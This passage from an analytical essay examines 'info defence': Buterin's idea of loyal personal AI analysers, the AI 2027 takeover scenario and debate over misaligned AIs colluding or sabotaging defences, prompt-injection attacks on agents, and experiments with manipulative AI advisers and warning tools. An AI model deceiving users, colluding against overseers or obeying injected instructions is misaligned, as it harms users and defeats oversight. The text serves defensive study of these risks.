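Reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is more easily in cyber defence than in info defence. A thief who empties a stranger's digital wallet is clearly the attacker, but people often disagree about whether a post is a lie, an exaggeration or an unpopular truth. Buterin therefore thought info defence had to draw on the judgement of many people.

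His model was X's Community Notes, which favours corrections that people across the political spectrum approve of, even if other corrections get more votes. Suppose that 1,000 readers on the left and 1,000 on the right rate two notes. The first is approved by 950 readers on the left and 250 on the right, and the second by 600 and 550. A simple vote would choose the first note, by 1,200 to 1,150. A rule that scored each note by its lower approval rate would choose the second, by 55 per cent to 25. Community Notes uses more complex mathematics for the same purpose.

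Buterin liked that no official decides what is true. He suggested building something similar into browsers to cover the whole internet, as Forethought also proposed two years later. He also wanted cryptocurrency wallets to warn their owners before they approve a fraudulent payment. He admitted that "defence" was a stretch for some of these tools, which mainly help well-meaning people reach agreement.

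### From shared tools to a personal analyser

The January 2025 essay describes a personal AI guardian in a story set in 2042, in which a new virus is spreading and the reader has an immune condition. An open-source assistant on the reader's own device recommends only the restaurants and events with the safest air, using readings from thousands of other people's air testers. This assistant doesn't have to argue with anyone. But the essay also lists three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, releasing a plague or persuading people. It assigns info defence to the threat of persuasion.

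Buterin gave the personal guardian that job in July 2025, in his response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others had published in April. In the scenario's darker ending, an American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has aligned its AI. A system named Consensus-1 eventually controls the world, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with engineered diseases.

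Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are now. He guessed that better air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3 and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together they would reduce it by a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

If each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, the average would fall below one and the outbreak would die out. Buterin did not think this made a war against an AI safe, but he thought an already powerful AI might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

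Defences are useful only if people want them, and an AI that controlled what people read might convince them that they did not need protection and that anyone who built defences was a criminal. Buterin proposed countering this with a less centralised internet and an AI on each person's own device that was explicitly loyal to that person. The superintelligent persuader would then face the user plus "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf".

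This argument has four conditions:

- Somebody has built an analyser nearly as capable as the persuader.
- The analyser is loyal to its user.
- The people who make the important decisions use it and listen to it.
- It takes less ability to expose manipulation than to carry it out.

Buterin recognised that getting everyone to use such a tool in time would be very difficult. He thought it might be enough to reach politicians, civil servants and programmers at certain companies, many of whom already consulted several AI systems before making decisions.

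### Whether the defender could keep up

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that no trustworthy rival would be close enough to the leader. He pictured the top companies buying, absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028. Even if a rival with an aligned AI survived, he thought being six months behind would probably still be too much, because the leader's stronger system might find a strategy the defenders had not considered, or sabotage their countermeasures.

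He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expected alignment to take more than three extra months. Buterin's first two conditions therefore conflict. A company that takes the time to align its analyser may fall too far behind for the analyser to be useful.

In the discussion that followed, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answered that a six-month delay seemed fine, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. This is a good reply about factories and robots, but the delay matters most for persuasion, which needs no construction and is the kind of attack the analyser is supposed to stop. An AI that already advised ministers could start at once, and six months might be long enough to talk them out of funding the defences.

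In 2023, Buterin considered a world of many AI systems with roughly equal power and doubted that the balance would last. His doubts came from Ethereum, whose community had needed deliberate effort to reduce the share of the network running a single program, Prysm, from above 70 per cent to below 45. He thought a balance between AI systems would be even harder to maintain. If the strongest system could improve itself, it might gain a permanent lead over the others.

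His proposals are partly meant to prevent this. He wants capable AI to be widely available, including as models that anyone can download, and he warns against racing to build one dominant system. Kokotajlo agreed on both points but doubted that the balance would last.

Buterin also proposed two measures to gain time. He preferred legal liability, which would extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks and so give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, governments could equip industrial AI chips with a lock that needs new signatures from three international bodies every week. By withholding their signatures, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He described both measures as stopgaps. The lock would give a few central bodies great power, but they could not use it to favour one side because it would stop everyone's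 chips at once.

Time might not help if the attacker is also the one developing the defences. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that in *AI 2027* the best AI systems are all on the same side. If a defensive technology threatened their plans, these systems could fail to invent it, or could produce a poor version.

Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's employees test their AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and asking human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the employees would have some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that they would act on it. He argued that outsiders can already think of ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, but they don't agree that the company must be evil because it hasn't adopted them. Finnveden replied that a whole company would have far more influence over its AI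 than a few critics have over OpenAI, and Kokotajlo accepted that this would be a different situation. The test is therefore most useful to a company that, unlike OpenBrain, already distrusts its AI.

### Whether the defender is loyal

Kokotajlo also objected that in the scenario's darker ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Running the analyser on a personal device doesn't solve this, because the model's aims still come from its training. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, thought the more important question was whether people could tell that an AI was aligned. A user who can't tell a loyal analyser from a disloyal one gains little from having a loyal one.

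Using several analysers might help, as Rushing proposed for politicians' advisers. If each of three analysers exposes a lie half the time, and they fail independently, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one will expose it. But Demski noted that even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. Analysers trained in similar ways could miss the same lies without coordinating.

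The AIs might also agree to lie. Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils, even if different companies had built them.

Davidson asked why AI systems would side with one another rather than with humans. Any one of them could expose the rest in return for a reward. Humans could back their promise of a reward with contracts and courts, while an AI that was lying to humans and planning to break the law would give other AI systems little reason to trust it.

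Finnveden saw two weaknesses in this. Even if a generous offer would prevent a takeover, he put the chance of humans making one below 50 per cent. And if AI systems far more intelligent than humans accused one another, people probably could not tell which was honest. Davidson conceded that superintelligent systems would eventually become competent at making deals, while humans might not. But he still thought a few people could make a credible offer without everyone's consent, and that an AI with modest wants would not need to be offered much.

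Davidson's argument gives people a reason to reward AI systems that inform on others, but it does little to protect the analyser's user. She can't check a superintelligent informer's story herself, and the informer may be making a false accusation to remove a rival.

### Whether people would listen, and whether checking is easier

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky questioned whether defensive AI would be ready in time. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis (delusions that some people develop in long conversations with chatbots), and why nobody had built it beforehand. One missing product is weak evidence about defence in general, but this threat was far milder than a superintelligent persuader, and Buterin's plan requires the defender to exist before the first serious attack.

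Giving decision-makers an AI adviser independent of OpenBrain is also difficult. OpenBrain's nearest rival in the scenario is DeepCent, a Chinese company. Kokotajlo argued that American leaders would not trust an analyser from DeepCent, and should not, because DeepCent has raced just as recklessly and its AI is also misaligned. Officials may consult several AI systems, as Buterin says, but those systems would not give independent advice if they were all built on OpenBrain's model.

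Buterin assumes, without arguing for it, that a slightly weaker analyser can expose a stronger persuader. Research on debate between AI systems only partly supports this assumption, since rhetorical tricks could sway the human judges. But the analyser can at least check a figure or a link without being as eloquent as the persuader.

In his 2023 essay, Buterin imagined an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old. He thought that the adult, given enough time to talk, could probably get the child to sign a paper setting him free. A nine-year-old friend would not protect the child much, but a lawyer would, even one somewhat less clever than the adult. The analyser likewise has to be close to the persuader's level, so the argument again depends on the size of the lead.

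Much also depends on the persuader's goal. A swindler needs his victim to send money, so a guardian can often stop him by getting the victim to wait a day. Consensus-1's goal is for people to do nothing about their defences, so delay would help it. The analyser would have to convince its user to act, perhaps at great expense and against the advice of more capable systems. It would need to be good at persuading as well as checking, and its user would have to trust it not to misuse its skill at persuasion.

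### The assistant Buterin built for himself

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Buterin described his attempt at a private and secure assistant. AI agents such as OpenClaw had become very popular, but strangers could take control of them by hiding instructions in text the agents read. The security firm HiddenLayer demonstrated this by having OpenClaw summarise web pages, one of which contained instructions to download and run a program. Buterin's post included a joke version of the attack, a one-sentence instruction for any language model reading it to send away its owner's cryptocurrency.

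His system restricts the model in several ways:

1. The model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 35 billion parameters, runs on a laptop, so he doesn't have to send private data to an AI company.
2. He runs it mostly inside a sandbox, where it can see only the folder he is working in and any other files he has allowed.
3. A separate program controls access to his email and Signal messages. The model can read them and write to Buterin himself without asking.
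4. If the model wants to write to anyone else, a window opens and Buterin has to confirm the message.

He advises developers of AI tools for cryptocurrency wallets to require the same kind of confirmation, although allowing up to $100 a day in payments without it might be reasonable.

Buterin's general rule is that a risky action should need approval from both the human and the model, and that the human should be able to overrule the model only with difficulty or after a delay. The program enforces only the human's approval. In one test, though, the model objected on its own when Buterin told it to send an email that looked like a scam. It refused at first, and on the second attempt it prepared the message but warned him to reconsider.

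Buterin hopes that humans and models fail in different ways. If the human misses a share *h* of harmful actions, the model misses a share *m*, and their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past both is

*h* × *m*

If a human misses 20 per cent and a model misses 10, only 2 per cent would get through both. But in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, the testers missed 86.4 per cent and the guard missed 11. Together they would miss 9.5 per cent, so the human adds very little. Buterin's design may do better because he confirms only messages to other people, and someone who sees few requests is more likely to read them.

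The larger problem was the model's limited ability. When Buterin asked for the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back, it gave 312.5 kilometres instead of 2,768. It also kept failing at a hard cryptographic programming problem, so he gave it to Claude, which solved it on the first attempt. He concluded that local AI was far too weak for many of his most important tasks.

For those, he would like a local model to remove private details from a question and send the rest anonymously to a stronger model. This would protect the user's privacy but not guarantee loyalty, because the stronger model would still write the answer. The local model might not be loyal either. Buterin's list of threats includes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a maker trains into a model to serve the maker's interests when triggered. Users can download the model but usually can't inspect how the maker trained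 it.

### Taiwan's Message Checker

Buterin proposed the analyser in 2025 and gave Message Checker, an app from the Taiwanese company Gogolook, as an example of an early version. The app scans messages on the user's phone and checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. According to Mashdigi's *Gogolook launches a new anti-fraud app*, it draws on Gogolook's database of high-risk websites, the work of fact-checking organisations and a database used to monitor cryptocurrency transactions. If a scammer texts the user that her bank has frozen her account, for example, the app can find that the link in the message leads to a known scam site and warn her before she enters her password.

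Gogolook had earlier worked with another Taiwanese guardian, a chatbot named Auntie Meiyu. The Taiwan FactCheck Center reports that a developer created it in 2018 to deal with false stories that older relatives were posting in family group chats. Correcting an aunt in front of the whole family is embarrassing, so people let the chatbot do it. As an outsider, the chatbot could do this without being more intelligent than the family.

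Message Checker fits Buterin's idea that info defence is collective, because each phone scans its owner's messages using information that many people have gathered. The app is useful against mass fraud, since a database of scams can list a fraudulent website. It provides little evidence about resisting a superintelligence, because the database cannot contain an argument that a persuader has just composed for one particular person.

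It is also unclear how much fraud the app has prevented. Gogolook counted about 25 million scam calls and texts in Taiwan in 2025, nearly 37 per cent fewer than the year before (Taipei Times, 2026). This was the steepest fall in Asia, and Gogolook attributed it to government policy and cooperation with businesses. The figures measure attempted scams, whereas an app that warns the recipient should mainly reduce the number of people who fall for them.

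### What software security showed in 2026

Buterin's confidence in defence depends partly on his forecast that if everyone has access to an AI that is excellent at finding software flaws, developers can run it on their programs before releasing them, leaving attackers little to find. He expected flaws to persist where it is hard to specify what a program should do, and in unimportant software, where companies would rather add features. He also warned that attackers would do well in the short term if they alone had the AI.

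In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model first to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

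Even so, the project reported far more flaws than were fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent of the total had therefore been fixed.

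Buterin's forecast could still hold, because it is about the long run and mainly about new software, while the maintainers in Glasswing were working on programs already in use. If an AI reports *f* flaws a month and maintainers repair *r*, the backlog grows by *f* − *r* a month, and an attacker's AI might find any flaw that is still open. Better bug-finding doesn't help unless repairs speed up too. The defenders' head start was also brief, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, in June.

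Even if Buterin is right about software, his argument does not carry over to persuasion. A developer can fix a program and send the new version to every user, but nobody can fix people's susceptibility to flattery or fear that way. Developers can also test a program before releasing it, whereas people form many of their beliefs long before anyone thinks to check them.

A local defender would lag behind the best closed models because it would have to use an open-weight model, meaning one that people can download and run themselves. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind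 on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

Kokotajlo said he would feel more optimistic if the gap were three months, and he thought a six-month lead was probably too big. An American official who refused to rely on a Chinese model would go from a three-month gap to a six-month one. Kokotajlo's point about DeepCent already applies in a milder form, since the most capable analyser that the official could run privately comes from a rival country. Buterin's assistant also uses a Chinese model.

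A defender on an ordinary laptop would be further behind than these figures suggest. Buterin's fastest laptop could not run the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and the leading open-weight models are usually much larger. In January 2025 he estimated that laptops were about five years behind supercomputers. Raschka's comparison also covers only public models, and a company's most persuasive AI might be unreleased.

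The same delay would matter more if progress sped up. If AI improved ten times faster, a model three months behind would be as far behind as one 30 months behind at today's pace. The delay matters much less for everyday fraud, because many swindlers can use only the models that everyone else can. Buterin's suggestion of starting with scam protection therefore looks sound, even if the analyser never catches up with a superintelligence.

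## Guardian assistants built from language models

Message Checker works best on scams that somebody has already reported. A language model can also judge whether the sender of a message that isn't in any database is pressuring or misleading the reader. Any guardian against new kinds of manipulation needs this ability. In 2026, researchers described in some detail what such a guardian could do for one person, and several groups tested whether its warnings change people's decisions. Google had already built a narrower version into its phones.

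### Forethought's angels on the shoulder

In January 2026 Forethought sketched five tools that it called "angels-on-the-shoulder", meant to help people make decisions they would still stand by later. A recommender system would ask people, days later, which articles and videos had been worth their time, and use the answers to choose what to show them. A tutor would build courses around what a person already knows. A briefing tool would act as a chief of staff for anyone facing a decision, and a coach would ask questions while the user thought a problem through. The fifth tool, the guardian angel, would run on top of a person's email, chat, documents and phone and interrupt when they were about to make a mistake.

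Imagine that Dana is still at work at nine in the evening. She has written an email accusing a colleague of lying, and has copied in the whole department. The guardian angel would deal with it in three steps:

1. It gathers context. It reads the draft and the recent messages between the two colleagues, checks who will receive the email, and finds a deadline in Dana's calendar for the next morning. Forethought would keep this information on her own device where possible.
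2. It runs risk detectors. Some look for a particular kind of trouble, such as a legal, financial or privacy problem, damage to her reputation or a quarrel. Others look for signs that she is tired, rushed or upset and so in a poor state to decide.
3. It picks a response that fits the severity, from silence up to an explicit warning with its reasons or, if Dana has turned the option on, a message to someone she trusts.

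Whenever the guardian interrupts, Dana can ask for an alternative, such as a calmer draft, a delay until morning or a second opinion from a colleague. She can also send the email as it is. Alerting an outsider needs more care. Abby's guardian called her parents only when she failed to answer, but this one might contact Dana's sister while Dana is awake and disagrees with it. Dana would have to decide beforehand what it may pass on.

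Forethought calls its sketches a rough research note. It thinks no part of the guardian angel is obviously out of reach, but connecting it smoothly to everything a person uses would be a major software project, and running the AI models might be expensive. It also expects that many people won't care enough to look for such a tool, and that those who do will have to trust it with nearly everything they write. Forethought therefore suggests starting with organisations where mistakes are costly, such as finance firms that want to catch a bad trade before it goes through.

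Some people may also find a guardian angel paternalistic. Forethought advises presenting it as a way to catch silly mistakes rather than to enhance human judgement. This would change only how the assistant is described unless it also limited what the detectors looked for. Sending an email to the wrong client is a mistake by the sender's own standards, but Dana could reasonably disagree with her software's assessment that an email is unkind.

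A special tool may also be no better than an ordinary chatbot, since anyone can already paste a draft into ChatGPT and ask whether to send it. A special tool could gather the context by itself, learn from professional coaches, and measure its success by what users think after careful reflection. Forethought accepts that these advantages might turn out not to matter, in which case it would be better to persuade chatbot companies to improve their own products. The strongest case for a separate tool is the guardian angel, which acts without being asked, because an angry person is unlikely to ask for advice. But a chatbot company could add the same monitoring to its own assistant, and would already have the users.

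### How many false alarms a person would put up with

Forethought expects people to switch a guardian angel off unless it is very reliable. Some arithmetic shows how reliable it would have to be. Let *r* be the share of a person's actions that she would regret, *d* the share of those that the guardian catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. The number of false alerts for each true one is

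*f* × (1 − *r*) / (*d* × *r*)

Suppose Dana takes 200 actions a day that the guardian can see, including messages, purchases and posts, and would regret 1 in 1,000 of them, or one every five days. Even a guardian that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of her other actions would give her about four false alerts a day, or about 21 for every true one.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | False alerts for each true one |
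|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | Four a day | 21 |
| 0.5 per cent | One a day | 5 |
| 0.1 per cent | One every five days | 1 |

Catching more of the mistakes would barely help because, as with guard models, harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones. A guardian that caught every mistake but still flagged 2 per cent of harmless actions would give 20 false alerts for each true one.

Dismissing 21 false alerts at ten seconds each would take Dana three and a half minutes, which is worth it to avoid one serious regret. The bigger problem is that Dana would learn that the alerts are nearly always wrong, and would probably dismiss the true one out of habit. The people who tested Claude Code's approval requests became less likely to stop a dangerous command as the requests accumulated. If Dana will keep reading alerts only while at least half of them are right, the false-alarm rate has to fall to just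 under 0.1 per cent, about a twentieth of the original figure.

The guardian could also watch fewer things. Suppose three-quarters of the actions Dana regrets are among the ten riskiest she takes each day, such as payments to strangers and emails written in anger. If the guardian watched only those ten, it would give about 1.4 false alerts for each true one, with no improvement in accuracy. It would miss more than a quarter of her mistakes, but she might still be reading its alerts a month later. One of Forethought's suggested first projects, a plug-in that checks for heated emails, is narrow in this way, and so is the revived Guardian Angel, which watches only a patient's health.

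It also helps if the guardian matches its response to its confidence. It could show a faint cue when confidence is low and an explicit warning only when it is very high. Alerting an outsider would require the strictest standard, because a false alarm would embarrass Dana as well as waste her time.

### The warden experiment

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a guardian with a single task, warning people when an AI adviser is manipulating them. In a preregistered trial, meaning that they published their hypotheses and methods beforehand, 120 people recruited online each made decisions in four scenarios:

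- Hiring: the participant chooses between two job candidates, and a manipulative adviser promotes the weaker one.
- File access: a coding assistant helps to set up a website, and a manipulative one tries to get access to the user's entire home directory.
- Board pitch: the participant chooses between a safe and a bold business strategy, and a manipulative adviser pushes the bold one although the data suggest it may pay less.
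- Investment: the participant chooses one of three simulated funds, and a manipulative adviser steers people towards one that earns the broker a high fee.

For each participant, the adviser was honest in two randomly chosen scenarios and had a hidden goal in the other two. Some participants also had a "warden", a second language model that read the conversation and could send them private notes. The warden could not block the adviser's messages or read the adviser's private reasoning. Its instructions were to warn participants about clear signs of manipulation, such as false urgency or growing pressure after a refusal, and to stay silent if it had only a vague suspicion. Each note was two or three sentences long and suggested one concrete action. In the file access scenario, for example, the warden pointed out that a website project did not need access to all of the user's personal files.

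The adviser was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model. The manipulative adviser got the decision it was pushing for 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points in the investment scenario, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch. In the hiring scenario it was 19 points and not statistically significant.

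This is a large effect for an ordinary model with a short set of instructions, but about three in ten decisions still matched the adviser's hidden goal. Some of these participants may have made the same choice without an adviser, but the study had no group without one for comparison.

#### What the warden cost honest advisers

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring scenario, it too often mistook normal discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment scenario, it encouraged some users' fear of the worst outcome and treated the adviser's honest interest in the best average return as a possible trick.

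The other two scenarios were less worrying. When users hesitated to give an honest coding assistant access to a folder, they generally offered something narrower, such as uploading one file or pasting the text it needed. In the board pitch, the warden even moved people towards the better choice.

Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. Let *m* be the share of advisers that are manipulative. Per 100 decisions of each kind, the warden prevents 35 bad ones with manipulative advisers and causes 8.6 with honest ones. If all bad decisions are equally costly, it helps overall when

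35 × *m* > 8.6 × (1 − *m*)

which is true when *m* is above about 20 per cent. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much damage as an unnecessary refusal, the threshold falls to about 2.4 per cent. A warden like this one therefore makes more sense for a conversation with a stranger's sales agent than for everyday questions to an assistant that has earned the user's trust.

#### Whether a weaker warden is enough

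The experiment gives some support to Buterin's hope that a slightly weaker analyser could expose a stronger persuader. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in 14 scenarios, with language models playing the users too. Without a warden, adversaries reached their goals in 34.7 per cent of cases. A warden no more capable than the simulated user reduced this to 13.5 per cent, and one as capable as the adversary reduced it only slightly further, to 10.8 per cent.

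In the simulations, adversaries succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain the danger than when it could only send a fixed risk warning. The simulated results may not apply to people, because the simulated users mostly followed the warden's advice far more closely than human participants did. The warden's harm to honest advisers was also greater in the simulations, at 14.8 points.

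These results don't show how well a warden would work against a superhuman persuader. The adversaries were commercial models using familiar methods such as guilt and peer pressure. Their general instructions did not mention a warden, so the experiment provides little evidence about an adversary that plans around one. The conversations lasted 9 to 11 turns, the participants' average age was under 30, and the money and jobs were imaginary.

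Wachowiak and colleagues also tested the effect of personalisation, which Harari had feared most. In one of each participant's two manipulative conversations, the adviser received the person's scores on a personality test and answers about programming, investing and chatbots. This made no significant difference, although the trial may have been too small to detect one. The adviser also had much less information than a real assistant, which might hold years of a person's messages.

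### A watchdog that barks at flattery

A second trial compared ways of giving a warning. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, put an animated dog beside a chat window. A separate language model checked each of the chatbot's replies for five kinds of manipulation, including flattery, favouring a brand and pretending to have human feelings. In two of the five groups, the dog barked when the model flagged a reply, and the screen showed the suspected type of manipulation with a question for the user to think about.

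The 150 participants used the chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to research a work presentation. Ten of its 28 replies followed instructions to manipulate participants. In one, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than a nearby alternative. Half the participants who got no warnings chose that hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got warnings they could dismiss. Across all the manipulative replies, these warnings reduced the share of recommendations participants followed from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent.

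The researchers had expected a more demanding warning to work best, but participants who had to write a reply to the dog before continuing still followed 63 per cent of the recommendations. Two other groups learned about manipulation before they began and followed about 60 per cent. None of these groups differed significantly from the group that had no help. However, with only 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed modest benefits, and it did not show that the dismissable warning was better than the one that required a reply.

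Participants could press a button to flag manipulative messages, but 80 per cent never flagged one. People who received the successful warnings were no more likely to use the button than the others, and did not report noticing more manipulation afterwards. This worries Poonsiriwong and colleagues, because a tool that changes decisions without making people more aware of manipulation is a second layer of persuasion, which a dishonest operator could exploit. They want independent auditors to check such tools. The warnings in this trial did at least name the suspected problem and leave the choice to the user, so they informed people even if few remembered it later.

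The false-alarm rate measured in the trial was much higher than the 2 per cent in Dana's case. In the group with dismissable warnings, the model raised about four false alarms over 18 replies that were supposed to be harmless, a rate of 23 per cent. A few of those replies may have been manipulative by accident, but human coders found manipulation in only 2 per cent of the supposedly harmless replies they checked. The model agreed with the script 92 per cent of the time when the researchers selected it, but only about 80 per cent of the time in the trial.

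Participants still got roughly two correct warnings for each false one, because more than a third of the replies were manipulative. If only one reply in 100 were, the same model would give about 26 false alarms for each correct warning. The real proportion depends on what counts as manipulation. Chatbots often flatter people, and an assistant that warned about every compliment might be right most of the time and still be unbearable to use.

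### What a perfect detector could achieve

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested how much accurate warnings of manipulation would help. Their system, DISARM, didn't have to detect the manipulation. It took its warnings from the manipulative chatbot's plan, which recorded the tactic and hidden aim the chatbot had chosen before writing each reply.

In an early version, people mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the conversation but read short labels under the chatbot's messages. The final version therefore interrupted the user only once, after the chatbot's third reply, to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. After that, labels identified emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could click to see the suspicious phrase highlighted, with an explanation and the hidden aim.

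In the study, 488 people rated how true a statement was on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with the chatbot. Their beliefs moved towards the view the chatbot was promoting by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 per cent.

In ordinary use, a guardian would not have access to the manipulator's plan. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its answers barely agreed with those of two human annotators, scoring 0.01 to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49, so the task may be unclear as well as difficult. Coders in the watchdog trial reached 0.78 on whether a reply was manipulative, probably because the trial's scripted manipulations were more obvious.

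The 78 per cent figure therefore suggests what DISARM might achieve if somebody solved the detection problem. The experiment also did not measure any harm to honest systems, because every chatbot in it was manipulative. Participants might have rejected good advice just as readily if the labels had been wrong.

Even with accurate warnings, people offered no resistance in about 40 per cent of their messages. When they did push back, they usually disputed what the chatbot said or asked for something more specific, and rarely challenged its motives. Smith and colleagues worry that a protective interface could reassure people so much that they keep talking to a manipulator when they ought to leave. Their experiment could not test this because it required everyone to send at least seven messages.

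### Scam warnings on phones

Scams are an easier target than manipulation in general, because whether a caller is a prosecutor is a matter of fact. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a common Korean fraud in which the caller claims to be a prosecutor and says that the victim is involved in a crime. They trained a small language model on 571 real cases to detect the scam and predict what the caller would say next. The prediction is useful because scammers learn to explain warnings away, for instance with forged court documents. If the phone has just told the victim to expect such documents, they should make the victim more suspicious.

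Kim and colleagues had 98 people listen to 40 lines of a scammer's script in a simulated call and rate their suspicion at five stages. By the last stage, when the caller announced a summons, average suspicion was 4.43 without AI help, 5.63 after a single warning and 5.73 with warnings and predictions throughout. The AI clearly made people more suspicious, but the predictions added little to the effect of a single warning. Unlike real victims, the participants had been told in advance that the call might be a scam, and they could not lose money.

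The best of their trained models correctly classified about 98 per cent of the test conversations and raised false alarms on roughly 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The harmless conversations were all about police summonses, so the false-alarm rate may not apply to ordinary calls from a bank or a delivery driver. Many other projects report only this kind of accuracy. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025), for example, tests how well language models detect phone scams but leaves the models' effect on users to future research.

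Google has released similar warnings. *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, which announced them in 2025, describes AI that runs on the phone and looks for suspicious patterns during a conversation. If a caller asks for payment in gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning. The feature never listens to calls with the user's contacts. This protects privacy and should reduce false alarms, since most frauds come from strangers.

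By early 2026, the call warnings were available on Google's Pixel phones in 12 countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. Google says they help millions of people. It describes an IT professional who stayed on the line with a caller convincingly posing as a bank employee until a warning made him pause, hang up and check his account.

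The story is plausible and fits the experiments, but Google has published much less evidence than the researchers have. It cites its own research and a survey of early users to support its claim that the alerts help people avoid scams, but doesn't give the results. A security firm rated Android phones highly for fraud protection in an evaluation that Google paid for. Google also reports that Android protects users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That total includes everything Android blocks or flags as possible spam, so it doesn't measure how many people would otherwise have lost money or how many warnings were wrong. *Use Scam Detection*, a Google help page, says the feature is "not 100% accurate" but gives no error rate.

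A better test would turn the warnings on for a random half of the people willing to use them and compare how much money each half lost. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because the call warnings are off by default and cautious people may be more likely to turn them on.

Google gives its software more freedom when it can check a fact instead of judging a conversation. Google's *Android Security* describes a defence against callers who use AI to imitate a relative's voice. When a contact calls, the two phones exchange a hidden signal that confirms the call is coming from the contact's own device. This check is on by default. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, reported in October that a similar check for banks goes further. Android checks with the participating bank's app whether the bank made the call, and hangs up if it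 did not. Ending a call is a much stronger intervention than a warning, but it is easier to justify when the bank has denied making the call.

The same update shows how the need for more capable AI can conflict with privacy. Pogorelec describes a new optional mode in which larger Gemini models judge the intentions of unknown senders. Those models run in Google's data centres, whereas the earlier scam detection ran entirely on the phone. Google says it encrypts the messages and cannot read them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues would still prefer a guardian to run on the user's own device, because a company that monitored enough conversations could work out which people are easiest to manipulate.

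## Which assumptions language models changed

In 1994 the designers of Guardian Angel worried about how to teach software enough medicine to be useful. Language models have since overturned many assumptions that they and other authors made. The table lists six. "Failed" means that an assumption no longer fits the technology, and "reversed" means that nearly the opposite is now true.

| Assumption | Who held it | Result |
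|---|---|---|
| The hard part is giving the guardian knowledge | Szolovits and colleagues; Weld and Etzioni | Failed: reliability and access to the user's situation are now harder |
| The guardian is a different kind of machine from the threat | Etzioni and Etzioni; Turchin | Failed: one model can do both jobs |
| Nobody can talk the guardian round | Implicit in Weld and Etzioni's planner and the Etzionis' circuit breaker | Reversed |
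| The guardian has no interests of its own | Etzioni and Etzioni | Failed: training gives it a slant |
| Guardians will be rare and costly | Goertzel (rare); Dickson (costly) | Reversed for assistants; partly true of constant monitoring |
| The threat comes from outside | Szolovits and colleagues; Harari | Held for illness and fraud; failed for advice |

### What a guardian needs to know

The guardians of 1994 would have known only what somebody had written down for them. A general-purpose language model starts out with far more.

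In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change people's minds about British policy issues in text conversations. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. They made roughly three checkable factual claims per conversation, while commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT made about 37.

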